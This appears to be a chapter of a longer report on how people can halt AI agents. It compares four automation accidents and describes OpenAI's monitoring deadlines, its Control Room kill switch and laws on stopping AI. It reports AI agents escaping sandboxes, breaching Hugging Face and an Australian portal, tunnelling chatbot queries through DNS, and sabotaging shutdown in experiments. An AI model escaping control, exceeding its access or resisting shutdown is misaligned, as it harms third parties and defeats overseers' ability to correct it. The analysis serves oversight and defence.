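The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied mainly on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze them. The investigators caught several errors in the agents' analysis and expect that others remain. They couldn't run the research model to test how it would behave under different conditions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without noting it in the text. Forlini (2026) points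 out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report also leaves out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

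## Four earlier accidents and what the investigators found

The outside team that examined OpenAI's agents worked from incomplete transcripts. Official investigators of some older accidents had flight recorders, sensor logs or trading records, so they could often time warnings and commands to the second. In the four accidents below, a person or a program intervened in a system with several acting parts, and harm followed or continued anyway. Only one involved AI in the usual sense, in a test car whose software classified the objects around it and predicted their movements. The other three involved simpler automation that followed fixed rules: aircraft warning units, a broker's order router and a futures exchange's automatic pause.

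### A test car with two braking systems

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added an automated driving system to the car, a Volvo, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and the times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

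| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and begins a one-second hold on braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
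| 0.2 | The hold ends, and the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the pedestrian 4.4 seconds before it identified the danger. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

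Uber called the one-second hold "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder or more suddenly than Uber allowed. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, a reasonable concern because a sudden stop endangers the cars behind. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed a sudden stop.

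The one-second hold depended on the operator, but the car gave her no signal when the hold began. She was streaming a television show on her phone. After the hold, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the car slowed gradually and sounded an alert.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that full braking at the start of the one-second hold would have stopped the car just short of the pedestrian or slowed it enough to hit her at low speed. The car was then travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her. Police tests on that road suggest that full braking would have stopped it in about 21 metres, not counting the moment brakes take to build up force. Full braking at the end of the hold could have lowered the impact speed only to about 36 mph.

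But removing the hold alone would have achieved little. Uber also limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly braking could build up. The system would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking allowed, and only 1.2 seconds remained. With these limits in place, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the hold.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It puts the latest safe moment for full braking about 2 seconds before impact. This estimate is cautious because it seems to subtract the car's full stopping time from the time of impact, although a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed.

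The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and brake for them, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could have misread the other's signals. The module that controlled the brakes also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent a command. Uber avoided a conflict over the shared brakes by disabling one of the two systems.

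Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of how the pedestrian might have walked. Emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Braking that can't stop a car in time may therefore still prevent a collision, which is an argument against Uber's rule of braking hard only when the software expected to avoid the impact.

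Volvo assumed perfect sensors in its simulation, and it had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling at the upper end of the speed range Volvo had designed the system for. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and an ordinary Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing with both braking systems switched on. It had moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on when each system would have priority, and removed the one-second hold. Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking, but it now tested at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

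The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause and that Uber's poor oversight of its operators contributed. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had already disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking and restricted its own, so one person's attention was almost the only protection for people on the road.

### Opposite instructions at Überlingen

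Uber avoided a conflict between two control systems by switching one off. Two such systems were active on 1 July 2002, when a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two planes died.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a unit that warns pilots of nearby traffic. If two aircraft are about to come too close, their units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich was also responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. The table follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), which timed the events from the flight recorders and radio recordings. Times are in UTC.

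| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both TCAS units warn of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev begins to descend; in the same second, its unit says to climb and the Boeing's unit says to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing crew begin to follow their unit |
| 21:34:59 | A Tupolev pilot points out the instruction to climb, and the captain replies, "He is guiding us down" |
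| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledge it |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's unit says to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't take it in |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's unit says to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller took almost eight seconds to give his instruction. As he was finishing, the Tupolev's TCAS unit issued the opposite one, but the crew had already begun to follow his. When he repeated his instruction seven seconds later, he had no way of knowing about the TCAS command.

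Either intervention would probably have worked alone. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in a simulation that the aircraft would have stayed safely apart if both crews had followed the first TCAS advice. The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

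The BFU found that international regulations, national rules and manufacturers' instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crews had no consistent rule for this situation. The TCAS units also adapted poorly when one crew did not comply. The Tupolev's unit kept advising a climb while the aircraft descended, and the Boeing's advised a faster descent. Engineers had already developed a modification that could reverse the advice in such a case. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the modification would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing crew had followed the reversed advice.

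The controller saw that the Tupolev had begun to descend and took this to mean he had resolved the conflict. He then turned to another workstation to deal with a delayed flight. The Boeing crew reported the TCAS advice 23 seconds after receiving it and 13 seconds before the collision. Their report was the only message that could have told him about the advice, but it overlapped with a radio call from the delayed flight. The BFU doubts that he could still have found an instruction certain to work.

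The controller could have acted much earlier. Zurich's radar system normally displayed a visual warning two minutes before aircraft were due to come too close, but maintenance had disabled it that night. He didn't fully understand which functions he had lost. His only qualified colleague was on a rest break, a practice the company had tolerated for years. Maintenance had also cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The lines were working again 55 seconds before the collision, but three calls from the centre in Karlsruhe then went unanswered.

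According to the BFU, the missing visual warning would have allowed the controller to separate the aircraft before TCAS became involved. An earlier instruction would have given him more time and made it less likely that the crew would receive a second, conflicting one. Similarly, the overseer of an AI system with an automatic safety mechanism would need to know when that mechanism acts and which instruction then has priority.

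### Knight Capital and the seven working servers

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent the stock market a huge number of orders that nobody had intended. The fault began with SMARS, a program that followed fixed rules to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. SMARS ran on eight servers. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market.

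Knight had written new code for SMARS, but a technician missed one of the eight servers when installing it. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on the old function, so when orders with that marker arrived, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old function. A change Knight made in 2005 had stopped the old function from detecting when a customer's order was filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market.

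Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system continued to trade. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders with the marker then activated the old function on those servers too.

Removing the newest code is often a sensible response to a fault that appears just after an update. Here it failed because the staff restored the old code but left the incoming orders unchanged. Those orders still contained the new marker, which had a different meaning in the old code. Rolling back an agent's work can fail in the same way if it restores the agent's files but not its memory or the messages other agents are sending.

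In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute. The average is only a rough guide to the cost of delay, because the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of the shares. The SEC doesn't say when the staff removed the code, so we can't tell how much of the loss that mistake caused.

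The fault also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. Some investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have, and others benefited.

Knight had signs of trouble before it lost any money. From about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in SMARS, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account. They couldn't quickly find its source because the account collected trades from several parts of the firm.

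At that point the staff could have stopped the harm on all eight servers by disconnecting SMARS from the market, without knowing which server was at fault. Disconnecting it would also have delayed legitimate customer orders, and the interruption would have been substantial because SMARS handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares. But the narrow repair required a correct diagnosis, and the staff's mistake was expensive because the system kept trading while they looked for the fault. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

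An automatic limit could have stopped the orders sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. A limit that low might have stopped trading on ordinary days, since the account also held positions from other sources. But at that rate, even a limit 100 times higher would have taken effect within two minutes.

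### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and largely recovered within minutes, an event now called the Flash Crash. Later that year, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, jointly published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The report describes two connected shortages of buyers. One was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and the other was in many individual shares and exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares.

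At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, using a program that set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The automation was simple, but its components reacted to each other in a way that no single firm had planned.

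At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, under a rule meant to prevent a chain of orders from driving the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The pause did not cover the stock market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices more than 60% away from their value moments earlier, some at a penny or less and others at $100,000. Exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled these trades after the market closed.

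Other pauses made the disorder in shares worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check what was happening. This protected each firm, but it removed buyers and sellers that the rest of the market relied on. In some shares, the only remaining offers were placeholders at absurd prices that nobody had expected to trade at. The exchange's pause stopped everyone in one market at once, but when a single firm paused, the others kept trading without it.

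The regulators connect the E-Mini's recovery with the exchange's five-second pause. They found that selling pressure eased during the pause and buying interest increased. The connection is plausible because five seconds is a long time for trading programs. The large sell program also kept running until about 2:51, so the price didn't recover simply because that seller had finished.

How much the pause achieved is still open to dispute. It came after a steep fall, when low prices might soon have attracted buyers anyway. The regulators had no similar market without a pause to compare it with, so the timing of the recovery doesn't prove that the pause caused it. The continued disorder in shares doesn't settle the question either, because it could mean that shares needed their own pause or that the pause in the E-Mini mattered less than the return of buyers there.

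### Where each intervention failed

| Accident | Main failure | What a faster response could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Late detection by both the software and the operator | Full braking a second earlier could have prevented the death |
| Überlingen | A conflicting command | An instruction before the TCAS advice could have avoided the conflict, but a faster repetition would not have |
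| Knight Capital | Action on the wrong component | Disconnecting the whole router sooner would have reduced the loss, but removing the code sooner could have increased it |
| Flash Crash | A pause that covered only one part | An earlier pause in the E-Mini might have limited the fall but would still have left shares trading |

Each accident involved more than one failure. The controller at Überlingen also detected the danger late, and Knight's staff missed 97 warnings. Still, the remedy depends on which failure was the main one. A quicker stop mechanism would have been most useful in Tempe, where the car still had room to brake when the software recognised the emergency. Knight's staff could act on the servers throughout but chose the wrong action.

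In three of the accidents, the intervention also relied on a wrong assumption about another component. Uber relied on the operator to respond in an emergency, but the operator wasn't watching. The controller assumed the Tupolev crew had received only his instruction, and Knight's staff assumed the old code would handle new orders safely. A bank's overseer could make a similar mistake by stopping the fee agent without knowing that an automatic monitor had just told the credit agent to reverse its payments.

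### Reasoning from accidents

Like the incident collections discussed earlier, these four cases leave out interventions that worked, so they can't show how often a method fails. Removing new code made the fault worse at Knight, but it may solve the problem nine times out of ten elsewhere. If a company banned it because of this one case, its faults could last longer.

The same problem makes it hard to judge Uber's one-second hold. Its test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but the NTSB doesn't report how often the hold prevented a needless emergency stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software raised 200 false alarms for every real emergency and that each needless stop had a 1% chance of injuring somebody. Removing the hold would then cause an average of two injuries for each real emergency in which removing it might help. With ten false alarms for every real emergency,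 the average would be 0.1. We can't tell from the crash alone which ratio is closer to the truth.

The reports also differ in purpose. The NTSB and the BFU investigate to prevent further accidents and don't assign legal blame. The SEC order was part of a settlement in which Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its market access rule, so the order concentrates on controls that the rule required and gives few details about what staff knew minute by minute.

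*Final Report*, an independent analysis of the Überlingen investigation, found minor ambiguities and inconsistencies in the English version of the BFU's report. The BFU treats the German text as authoritative. These problems are unlikely to change the order of the main events, but they are a reason not to base an argument on a one-second difference.

Some conclusions about what different timing would have done are better supported than others. Volvo and Eurocontrol each changed one part of a recorded event and simulated the result, although Volvo assumed perfect sensors and Eurocontrol assumed that crews would follow the advice. Nobody can replay the Flash Crash without the pause, because the traders would have reacted to each other differently.

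An earlier command can also change what the other components do. If the controller at Überlingen had spoken ten seconds sooner, the Tupolev might already have been descending when the TCAS units generated their advisories. The units might then have directed the Tupolev to keep descending and the Boeing to climb, consistent with his instruction. But they could also have issued the same advisories they actually did, leaving the crew with the same conflict.

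## Response times and stopping rules set by developers and governments

The crews at Überlingen had no consistent rule about which of two commands to follow. Developers and governments have begun to write such rules for AI agents, a few with deadlines. A written deadline doesn't guarantee a prompt stop. One incident has already tested OpenAI's deadline, which is the most specific.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

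OpenAI adopted its deadline after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

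On 27 June, on-call staff were unsure about a suspicious run and let it continue. Under the new rule, staff who can't explain a severe alert have to pause the run. This is a sensible default for research, where a pause usually does little harm.

The monitoring covers reinforcement learning training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It covers all tool use by Astra, OpenAI's more capable model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

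The two periods add up to an hour, which is long enough for an agent to do something it can't undo. OpenAI describes another internal test in which a model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results to a public project on GitHub.

Half an hour would also be far too long for the bank's ledger. In that time, a fee agent that overcharges customers by $50 a second takes $90,000 from them, and at $300 a second it takes $540,000. A bank that adopted OpenAI's rule would need to base the deadline on how fast its own agents can do damage.

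### The run that took two and a half hours to stop

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tools returned nothing useful, it looked for another way onto the internet. It found a gap in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and hid questions to a public chatbot inside DNS requests. The times below come from Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), except the deadline, which follows from OpenAI's rule.

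| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first answer from outside |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system issues its highest-level alert |
| 10:05 | A reviewer sees the alert |
| 10:32 | The 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm end |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand |

Staff therefore missed the deadline by about two hours, a month after OpenAI had published it. The monitor and the reviewer were both quick, but an automatic stop meant to end the run failed. OpenAI admits that this led to confusion about whether the run should have ended. When an automatic stop fails without warning, the people relying on it can wrongly conclude that there is nothing to stop.

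The delay did little harm. The agent asked for the capital of France and then sent 18 more questions, and OpenAI considered the incident much less serious than earlier ones. One run can't show how often staff miss the deadline.

Responders had misread similar alerts in other runs. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, when an agent hadn't obtained the information it requested, they sometimes concluded that it had failed to get out, even though its requests had reached outside services. A responder who makes this mistake can dismiss a real alert as false and still meet the 30-minute deadline.

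OpenAI suspended evaluations and tool use for its most capable models after the incident, and training resumed on 1 October. Stopping faster might not have avoided this wider pause, because the gap in the network controls had also affected other runs.

### Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job from the model it uses. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out how it works:

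1. The program that runs a job registers with Control Room and receives an ID. Registration links the job to an approved safety case, which is a written argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. The program attaches the ID to every request for model output.
3. Before answering, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission and the engine produces no more output for that job.

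OpenAI says that further progress ends at most 35 seconds after the stop instruction. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* explains that the delay comes from storing permissions briefly so that the service can handle the volume of requests. OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay to zero.

The design works even if the job doesn't respond to the order, so an agent can't keep the model running by ignoring it. But a faster switch would have made almost no difference in September if staff had still taken two and a half hours to use it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitor can now give the order itself, which may be the bigger improvement. That would bring OpenAI closer to its stated goal of fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

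None of OpenAI's three time limits measures the whole period from onset to settled state.

| Limit | Clock starts | Clock stops | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes to issue an alert | The monitoring system surfaces a concern | OpenAI issues the alert | Anything the agent did before that, and behaviour that the monitors miss |
| 30 minutes to decide | The system pages the responders | They pause the activity or rule out a real problem | The agent's actions while they investigate |
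| 35 seconds to stop output | Control Room receives the order | The job can get no more model output | Detection, the decision, code that keeps running, and repairs |

Detection can take far longer than all three limits together. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public drug spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government 30 days after that. Australian authorities said the agent did not access any personal data.

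OpenAI has also tested its new monitors on a recording of the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. It is unclear which event OpenAI counted as the escape, since the agents had regained internet access about 76 hours before the breach. If OpenAI counted a later event, the alert came more than 30 minutes after they regained access.

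The 35 seconds also exclude whatever the job's own code does afterwards, because Control Room leaves that code running. Suppose the bank's fee agent has written and started a program that posts a charge every second. Cutting off the model would stop the agent from writing another, but the first would keep charging customers until somebody ended it separately.

If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse every request until it recovers. The Insider reports that this rule already applied to OpenAI's most advanced research and would soon cover the rest. The rule prevents an attacker from escaping control by disabling the service. In research, a breakdown wastes time, but at the bank it could leave transfers half finished, as a breakdown of Khan's gate could. OpenAI has installed Control Room across its research infrastructure, where few outsiders are waiting for the agents to finish, so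 its experience may not apply to agents that serve customers.

### Where people can halt a running agent

OpenAI can act on both the model and the program that uses it, but in most businesses these belong to different companies. Perez observes that the developer, the organisation using the system and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it. The methods range from reducing an agent's permissions, through revoking its identity, to enforcing a halt in hardware. The table shows what this would mean for the bank.

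| Place | What a halt there achieves | What may continue | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model service | The agent gets no new output | Programs and tool calls already under way | The model's developer or a cloud company |
| The program that runs the agent | The agent makes no new tool calls | Work it has handed to other services | The bank |
| Passwords and keys | The agent can't use the accounts they open | The agent itself, which may look for another route | The bank or the service that issued them |
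| The receiving service | The ledger or mail server rejects the agent's requests | The agent's actions everywhere else | The service's owner |
| The hardware | Everything on those machines stops | Copies elsewhere, and effects already produced | The data centre's operator |

A halt further down the table can be narrower than one above it. If all four of the bank's agents use one model, the developer could stop them all at once by cutting off the bank's account. If the cutoff came between the debit and the credit, the rent would leave one account without reaching the other. Revoking the fee agent's key to the ledger would leave the other three agents working. In a system like Control Room, agents that share a job ID stop together, so the overseer can stop just one of the four only if people have given it its own ID.

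Sometimes the only place to intervene is the one furthest from the source. Hugging Face, for example, ended the July intrusion from its own side without knowing whose agents were involved.

Perez argues that stopping an agent reliably requires controls it can't alter, because instructions alone don't ensure that it obeys. Perez cites a set of experiments with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's message. Those trials used models from 2025 in contrived situations. In a benchmark of more realistic, harmless tasks, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, among the lowest rates for any kind of misbehaviour tested. A bank that has to stop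 a faulty agent would still want a method that works in those cases.

### What laws and bills require

Laws on stopping AI rarely specify where in a system to intervene. Perez examined forty laws, proposals, guidelines and company policies from several countries and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what people must preserve, or when the system may run again.

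Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build in the means to halt it in a safe state, assess those means before selling the system and explain them in its instructions. The organisation that uses the system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. An explanatory passage in the Act leaves the overseer to decide "if, when and how to intervene", but the Act gives no test for judging the timing.

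These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules may never apply to some agents, since a program that posts bank fees might not count as high-risk.

Public authorities cannot use the built-in stop, but they do have powers over products. If a system breaks the rules, the national authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within fifteen working days. This deadline suits a defective product better than an agent that is currently overcharging people. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

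Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. In South Korea, any central government agency can ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the government only recommends that companies build the shutdown function, so a company might not have one when an agency asks it to shut a system down.

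The United States has no federal law that lets an authority halt a running AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model's output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut down the whole system. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after an incident that meets the bill's definition. The range of options matters because suspending one pattern of use would not interrupt other users' work.

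California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with interruption harm more directly. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, to state in advance when they would do so, and to consider whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that addresses the harm that stopping a system could cause.

New legal powers to stop AI agents would not be enough if nobody had built the technical means to use them. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for the final analysis. When a system spread false information or caused economic harm, the people who could have stopped it mostly lacked clear authority to do so. With physical and agentic systems, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop them.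 The classification depends on what the incident reports mention, so it is better evidence for this broad contrast than for the exact percentage.

### The dispute over general shutdown

Some legislators want a fast switch that stops everything. Julie Menin, who leads New York's city council, proposed in September that every AI system sold in the city have an off button. Infobae reports that her plan includes a fine of $25,000 per case, applied to each agent in a swarm. A swarm of 1,200 agents, about as many as used the main message board in July, could therefore bring a fine of $30 million. Senator John Kennedy compared his own bill to the wrist cord that stops a jet ski's engine if the rider falls off.

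A good argument for such a switch is that it doesn't require a diagnosis. Knight Capital's staff lost time and money because they tried to repair a trading system instead of disconnecting it. An automatic switch, if it works, also avoids delays like the one in September.

But stopping a jet ski rarely interrupts anyone else's work. An automatic switch also reacts to false alarms, as Infobae points out, and a general one applies their cost to every user. Suppose the choice is between freezing automatically and giving staff 30 minutes to check each alarm. Let $K$ be the harm that a freeze does whenever it comes. At $50 of overcharging a second, the automatic freeze is better if the chance that the alarm is true exceeds

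$$\frac{K}{90{,}000 + K}$$

If the freeze does $400 of harm, it is worthwhile even if only about one alarm in 226 is real. If it holds up payments across the bank and does $200,000 of harm, at least 69% of alarms must be real for it to be worthwhile. The calculation assumes that staff use the full 30 minutes and always reach the right answer, and both assumptions are doubtful. Still, it suggests that the two sides may disagree more about how much a stop would interrupt than about the value of speed.

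A developer may also have to stop a system for everyone because it has no way to stop it for only some users. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after somebody demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to Fable didn't return until 1 July. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear legal process based on technical facts.

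Fable had been public for only three days, so few people can have built it into their daily work. If agents at thousands of companies had relied on it for a year, the same order could have stopped many of those agents halfway through a task. The episode supports building narrower stops in advance, but not delaying a broad stop when the danger is serious and no narrower one exists.

### Practising a stop

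People may also fail to use a stop that works. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. It isn't clear from Perez's account whether the campaign made the difference, since the first death had also received a lot of publicity, but reminding riders costs little.

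Even trained professionals often don't follow stopping rules. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and fly around again, but they do so in only about 3% of cases. A bank that adopts a 30-minute rule should record how often staff follow it, including when an alert turns out to be false.

The bank could drill its agents along with its staff, using a copy of the ledger. After the order to stop, the fee agent would halt at once, the debit agent would start no new transfers, the credit agent would finish the open ones, and the notice agent would hold its emails until the accounts agreed. The bank could then measure the time from the order to the last effect and count the transfers left incomplete. Repeating the drill at random moments would show whether the result depends on when the order comes.

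Some of the orders in the drill should be fake. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had copied the owner's display name. OpenAI is training its models both to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions. These aims can conflict if an agent can't reliably tell a real order from a forged one, so the bank would have to provide a way to verify orders before the drill could be of much use.

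A successful drill would show only that agents that are working properly can stop together. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise that it is a drill. The bank could make the drill harder by programming one agent to ignore the order, then checking whether staff can revoke its access while the others finish their transfers.
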